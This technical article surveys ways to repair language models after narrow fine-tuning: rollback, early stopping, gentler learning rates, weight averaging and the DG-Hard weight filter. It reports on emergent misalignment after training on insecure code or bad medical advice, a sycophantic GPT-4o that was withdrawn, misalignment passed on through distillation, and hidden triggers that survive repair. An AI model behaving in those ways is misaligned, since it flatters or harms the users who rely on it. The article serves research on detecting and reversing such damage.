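A developer who kept a copy of the model from before the narrow training can return to it quickly, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. But a rollback discards unplanned improvements along with the new skill. Abro and Tahir (2026), in *Spectral Unforgetting*, trained two small models on seven tasks each, then gave the 14 resulting models nine tests unrelated to their training. Of the 126 scores, 30 fell by at least three points and 55 rose by at least three, so rolling back would have reversed more gains than losses.

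A rollback also fails when the flaw has entered data that developers reuse for later models, as the goblins did. The developer then has to clean the data too. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* cites earlier work in which misalignment passed from one model to another through distillation. It is unknown how often reused data undoes a rollback.

### Stopping earlier

If the developer saved several versions during the narrow training, they can go back only part of the way. This helps when the model learns the task before the damage appears.

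*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* tested this on emergent misalignment. The researchers trained GPT-4o and 12 open models, with 4 to 671 billion parameters, on insecure code. They also trained a second copy of each model on secure code, to separate the effect of the insecure examples from the effect of training in general. The models completed 240 sentences such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", and another model scored the completions from 0 to 10.

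GPT-4o became misaligned, but of the 12 open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, two of the largest, did so in both of their training runs. Three others became misaligned in one of their two runs. For each of the seven misaligned runs, the researchers looked for the latest saved version that did not differ significantly from its secure twin. That version had learned at least 90% of the task in five runs and 75% and 87% in the other two, for an average of 93%. One DeepSeek run had learned 93% of the task by step 8 of 40, and its misalignment rose sharply afterwards.

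Early stopping did much worse when the harmful data was closer to the behaviour being tested. All 12 models trained on reckless medical advice became misaligned, on average after learning only 39% of the task. Stopping any run early enough to prevent this left the model with less than 90% of the skill.

Even the results for code are only partly reassuring, because a small increase in bad behaviour may not show up as a significant difference, and a company rarely has a harmless twin of its model for comparison. The researchers also tried adversarial prompts on two models whose training they had stopped early. DeepSeek-V3.1 did about as well as its secure twin, but Qwen3-235B behaved like the fully trained model, so some of its misalignment had probably developed by then.

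Stopping early is a poor remedy for forgetting. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) reports that severe forgetting began early in training in its experiments, and concludes that fewer passes through the data would not have prevented it.

### Training more gently

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the model's weights. A developer can go back to the starting version and repeat the narrow training at a lower rate, but lowering the rate cannot repair a finished model.

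OpenAI's fine-tuning service returns only the finished model, so *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* cut GPT-4o's learning rate to 3% of the default instead of stopping training early. This reduced misalignment. The gap between the insecure model and its secure counterpart shrank from 2.38 points to 0.56, and the model kept 97.7% of its performance on the task.

The effect on general abilities can be larger. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that ordinary SFT lowered general scores by an average of 33.2 points. Lin and colleagues suspect that many such results come partly from learning rates that are too high. They trained three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters on about 10,000 medical calculations. With a learning rate of 0.000005, the models averaged 55.8% on the new task and 38.1% on tests of mathematics, programming and instruction-following.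 With a fifth of that rate, they averaged 53.4% on the new task, 2.4 points lower, and 69.2% on the general tests, about 31 points higher.

Their theory gives a reason. Suppose training has to improve the model's predictions on the new data by a fixed amount Δ, in steps of size λ. Under some assumptions, its predictions on the old data worsen by at most

$$k_1\Delta+k_2\Delta^{2}\lambda$$

where *k*₁ and *k*₂ depend on the model and the data. Smaller steps shrink the second term but leave the first, so the guarantee never reaches zero loss. The experiments agree, in that Lin and colleagues found no method that removed the trade-off completely.

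Joshi and colleagues used the same idea to re-examine the case for self-distillation. Shenfeld and colleagues had found that a model trained on chemistry lost one point of general ability with self-distillation and 12 with SFT. When Joshi and colleagues chose the learning rate and batch size for both new skill and retention, SFT gained 34.6 points in chemistry and lost only 1.4 on a broader set of general tests, while self-distillation gained 37.0 and lost 3.2. Much of the forgetting blamed on SFT in chemistry therefore came from the choice of learning rate and batch size. Training on bar-exam questions caused more forgetting with both methods. SFT gained 23.3 points on those questions and lost 9.9 elsewhere, while self-distillation gained 26.7 and lost 5.4.

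To find good settings with fewer training runs, Joshi and colleagues suggest starting with small batches, then lowering the learning rate if general ability falls by more than two points and raising it otherwise. This method found the best settings for two of the three tasks, using four runs per task instead of 21. Three general tests were enough to guide the choice, down from nine. Developers still need those tests because neither the training loss nor the distance the weights had moved indicated severe forgetting.

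A low learning rate works less well when the task consists of facts that are new to the model. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on facts about 200 invented authors. A small fixed rate reduced the average drop in scores on four general tests from 9.6 points to 1.5, but it also lowered accuracy on the new facts from 83.5% to 65.8%. The model scored 53.5% on those facts before this training.

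They propose changing the rate during training. They prove that the forgetting in one step is limited mainly by the learning rate multiplied by the square root of the current loss, so their method, FINCH, sets

$$\eta_i=\min\!\left(\frac{\eta_{\text{base}}}{\sqrt{\bar L_i+\varepsilon}},\;\eta_{\max}\right)$$

where *L̄*ᵢ is a running average of the loss and ε is a small constant. When the loss falls from 4 to 1, the learning rate roughly doubles. The model therefore takes small steps while the material is unfamiliar and larger ones later. FINCH reached 83.3% on the new facts with no average loss of general ability. The comparison may flatter it a little, because Prashant and colleagues chose the settings for ordinary SFT by accuracy on the new task alone, the practice that Joshi and colleagues criticise.

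In one case reported in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), the lower learning rate did more harm. Short training on reasoning examples reduced a 14-billion-parameter Qwen base model's instruction-following score from 64.2% to 54.3% at the higher rate and to 40.5% at the lower one. A second pass at the lower rate barely helped.

### Averaging with the starting model

Weight averaging needs no further training. The developer mixes the weights of the starting model with those of the trained one:

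$$\theta\;=\;(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{start}}+\alpha\,\theta_{\text{trained}}$$

Averaging the weights from before and after training keeps a fraction α of each change. If training moved a weight from 0.20 to 0.30, then α = 0.6 puts it at 0.26. Setting α = 0 is a full rollback and α = 1 keeps all of the training, so averaging is only worthwhile if some value in between gives a better model than either. Wolf and colleagues mixed weights in a similar way between rounds of feedback, and rewarded soups average the weights of several trained copies of a model.

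Researchers call the loss of ability during RLHF and related training the alignment tax. A 2024 study by Yong Lin and colleagues averaged models from before and after RLHF to reduce it. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, extended the idea to calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right on about 70% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 70%. They mixed base models with their finished chat versions, mostly using a variant of the formula that follows a curve instead of a straight line. These are the results for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3:

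| Share of chat model | Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | Calibration error | Following instructions (IFEval) | Hard mathematics | Avoiding toxic text (ToxiGen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 42.4% | 0.02 | 19.4% | 16.3% | 43.2 |
| 0.5 | 44.1% | 0.27 | 47.5% | 43.0% | 43.3 |
| 0.9 | 41.4% | 0.43 | 76.2% | 55.1% | 58.2 |
| 1 (chat model) | 39.8% | 0.53 | 77.1% | 55.8% | 86.4 |

The even mixture scored higher on the knowledge test than either parent and was half as miscalibrated as the chat model. Mixtures of this model could also give more varied answers than the chat model while remaining useful. Hu and colleagues present such mixtures as more accurate and better calibrated than the chat model, which is true on the knowledge test. But the even mixture lost 30 points on instruction-following, and much of a chat model's usability depends on following instructions.

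Safety suffered most, with the toxicity score (higher is safer) falling from 86.4 to 58.2 after adding only 10% of the base model. Hu and colleagues argue that no mixture is less safe than the base model, which anyone can already download. Their figures for a Qwen model don't quite support this, since all nine mixtures scored slightly below its base. Even if the claim held, a company that replaced its chat model with a mixture would be giving its customers a less safe model.

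Averaging has given mixed results after narrow SFT. In the medical experiments of Lin and colleagues, averaging raised general ability from 38.1% to 64.4% after training at the higher learning rate, but lowered the new skill from 55.8% to 40.1%. Training at the lower rate without averaging did better on both. Prashant and colleagues found that averaging caused more forgetting than ordinary SFT, with a loss of 15.7 points for Qwen compared with 9.6. The researchers chose each method's settings for the new task, which may have favoured heavily trained models with little of the original mixed in.

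A mixture takes so little work to produce that it can also serve as a last check before release. *L20-Edu-135M* (2026) reports that SFT slightly lowered the average test score of a very small language model, from 0.4141 to 0.4137. A mixture with 87.5% of the trained weights scored 0.4150. The paper calls this difference too small to show a general benefit, but the check prevented the release of a version that scored below its starting point.

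### Filtering the weight change

Averaging shrinks useful and harmful changes by the same proportion. Abro and Tahir's DG-Hard method is designed to keep the useful changes at full strength and remove the rest.

Most of a language model's weights are arranged in large tables of numbers, or matrices. For each matrix, let Δ be the trained weights minus the starting weights. Singular value decomposition rewrites this change as a sum of simple patterns:

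$$\Delta\;=\;\sum_i s_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each pattern pairs one direction in the matrix's input, *v*ᵢ, with one in its output, *u*ᵢ, and the singular value *s*ᵢ measures the pattern's strength. Abro and Tahir assume that a few strong patterns contain what the model learned about the task, and that training on small random batches adds weak, noise-like changes that cause most of the damage to other abilities.

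Random-matrix theory predicts how strong patterns made of pure noise can be. In a large square matrix with *n* rows, whose entries are independent noise with standard deviation σ, almost no singular value exceeds 2σ√*n*. The threshold that best separates a signal from such noise is slightly higher, at about 2.31σ√*n*. DG-Hard estimates σ from the median singular value, so the procedure needs only the two sets of weights:

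1. Subtract the starting weights from the trained weights.
2. Decompose the difference into patterns.
3. Set the threshold at 2.858 times the median singular value, or a slightly different multiple if the matrix is not square.
4. Delete every pattern at or below the threshold.
5. Add the remaining patterns back to the starting weights.

In a toy case with singular values 9, 4, 2, 1, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the median is 1. This puts DG-Hard's cutoff between 2 and 4, so it keeps only the patterns with strengths 9 and 4. An even average would keep all seven patterns at half strength.

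The method took minutes on a single graphics processor for models with 3 and 4 billion parameters. It relies on useful changes being strong and damaging ones being weak. Abro and Tahir acknowledge that it would delete a useful change spread across many weak patterns.

### Scoring a repair in four parts

After medical training, one Qwen model's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 93.0% to 1.1%, while other scores rose. Abro and Tahir therefore sort the nine tests for each trained model into those that training damaged by at least three points, those it improved by at least three, and the rest. With *B*, *F* and *M* for the scores of the starting, trained and repaired models, they measure:

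- **Healing**, the share of the damage repaired, (*M* − *F*)/(*B* − *F*), averaged over damaged tests.
- **Preservation**, the share of incidental gains kept, (*M* − *B*)/(*F* − *B*), averaged over improved tests.
- **Non-damage**, the share of unchanged tests on which the repaired model scores less than three points below the starting model.
- **Task retention**, the repaired model's score on the trained task divided by the trained model's, *M*/*F*.

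If training lowers a score from 80 to 60 and the repair brings it back to 75, healing is 75%, because the repair recovered 15 of the 20 lost points. The overall score combines the four measures with harmonic means, so it is zero if any of them is zero. A full rollback recovers all the lost points but keeps none of the gains from training, so its overall score is zero.

The table compares DG-Hard with averaging and three other methods. LoRA trains a small set of added weights instead of changing all the model's weights, V-SoftMask slows changes to weights that seem important for old abilities, and FAPM deletes most of the individual weight changes after training.

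| Method | Healing | Non-damage | Preservation | Task retention | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DG-Hard | 80.9 | 85.4 | 73.1 | 97.3 | 83.3 |
| Averaging | 76.3 | 90.2 | 55.8 | 97.5 | 76.4 |
| V-SoftMask | 14.3 | 97.6 | 94.7 | 99.6 | 39.7 |
| LoRA | 85.8 | 85.4 | 4.7 | 94.9 | 16.3 |
| FAPM | 86.9 | 97.6 | −6.2 | 77.8 | 0.0 |

DG-Hard's lead comes mostly from preserving incidental gains. A developer who cares only about old abilities and the trained task would see little difference between DG-Hard, averaging and LoRA. Averaging reversed slightly more of the worst losses. In mathematics, for example, it reversed 92% of the collapse, and DG-Hard reversed 88%. In a separate comparison across the 14 trained models, DG-Hard was best on seven and averaging on four, with three ties. Six of DG-Hard's seven wins were with the Qwen model.

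Task retention can also understate what a repair loses, because it compares whole scores instead of gains. If a model scored 80 before training and 90 after it, a repair that brought it back to 80 would lose the entire gain and still retain 89% of the score. The repairs with retention near 97% may therefore have lost more than 3% of the gain from training.

### Does the filter restore safety?

Abro and Tahir also report that DG-Hard restores safety without alignment data. They tested six of the 14 models, all trained on harmless material. The Llama model refused 88.0% of harmful requests before training on a reasoning task, 75.5% afterwards and 84.0% after the repair. The severity of its harmful answers returned only about halfway to its original level. Training the Qwen model to judge whether sentences answer a question raised the share of safe requests it refused from 2.8% to 15.6%, and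 the repair lowered it to 4.0%.

In one case, the repair left a model less likely to refuse harmful requests than it was at the start. Medical training had raised the Qwen model's refusal rate from 95.0% to 99.5%, and the repair lowered it to 91.5%. The results are better described as partial recovery than as restoration. The starting models had also already been through safety training, and DG-Hard would have no safety to restore in a model whose starting version was unsafe.

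These tests do not cover emergent misalignment or over-optimisation. In both, the bad behaviour may be a large part of what the model learned in training. A filter that keeps the strongest changes could therefore keep that behaviour too, whereas averaging would at least weaken it.

### Choosing a remedy

For a small model, a developer can try a rollback, an earlier saved version, averaging and DG-Hard within a day or so, and run the same four tests of recovery on each result. Retraining is worthwhile when each of these remedies fails a test that matters. This is most likely when the new skill is valuable and the damage is hard to separate from it, or when no clean earlier version exists. The table compares the quicker remedies with the main forms of retraining.

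| Remedy | Data needed | Cost | What it keeps | Evidence | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rollback | None, but a clean saved copy | Very low | Everything from before the training, nothing learned since | OpenAI's withdrawal of the sycophantic GPT-4o | Urgent harm, or any narrowing if the new skill is expendable |
| Early stopping | Behaviour tests for each saved version | Low | Most of the new skill, if damage comes late | *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*: worked in 5 of 7 code runs, failed on medical data | Emergent misalignment; over-optimisation caught before the true reward falls |
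| Lower or adaptive learning rate | The narrow data again, plus general tests | One or more new training runs | Most old abilities and usually most of the new skill | Lin and colleagues, Joshi and colleagues and Prashant and colleagues, on small models | Forgetting |
| Averaging with the starting model | None, beyond tests to choose α | Very low | Some of each model | Hu and colleagues: better calibration and variety, much weaker safety; mixed results after SFT | Lost variety, overconfidence and some forgetting |
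| DG-Hard | None | Low | The strongest weight changes | Abro and Tahir: 14 trained versions of two small models | Forgetting after training on harmless data |
| Repeated human feedback | New comparisons every round | High | Whatever raters notice and reward | Wolf and colleagues: restarting worked, continuing from a collapsed policy did not | Over-optimisation of a learned reward |
| Replay and other added objectives | General data or further reward signals | Moderate to high | Abilities that the objectives cover | Phan and colleagues: kept old skills during reasoning training | Preventing forgetting |
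| On-policy distillation | General prompts and an earlier model | Moderate | The new skill, if the prompts don't draw on it | Chen and colleagues: recovered 39% and 81% of lost general ability | Forgetting that has already happened |
| Preference training for variety | Prompts and answers from the base model | Moderate | Most of the chat model's quality | Samuel and colleagues: recovered 55–72% of lost variety | Lost variety |
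| SFT on good examples | About a hundred to several thousand examples | Low to moderate | General skills, but perhaps also hidden triggers | Wang and colleagues: fast recovery; Dubiński and colleagues: some misbehaviour remained | Emergent misalignment |
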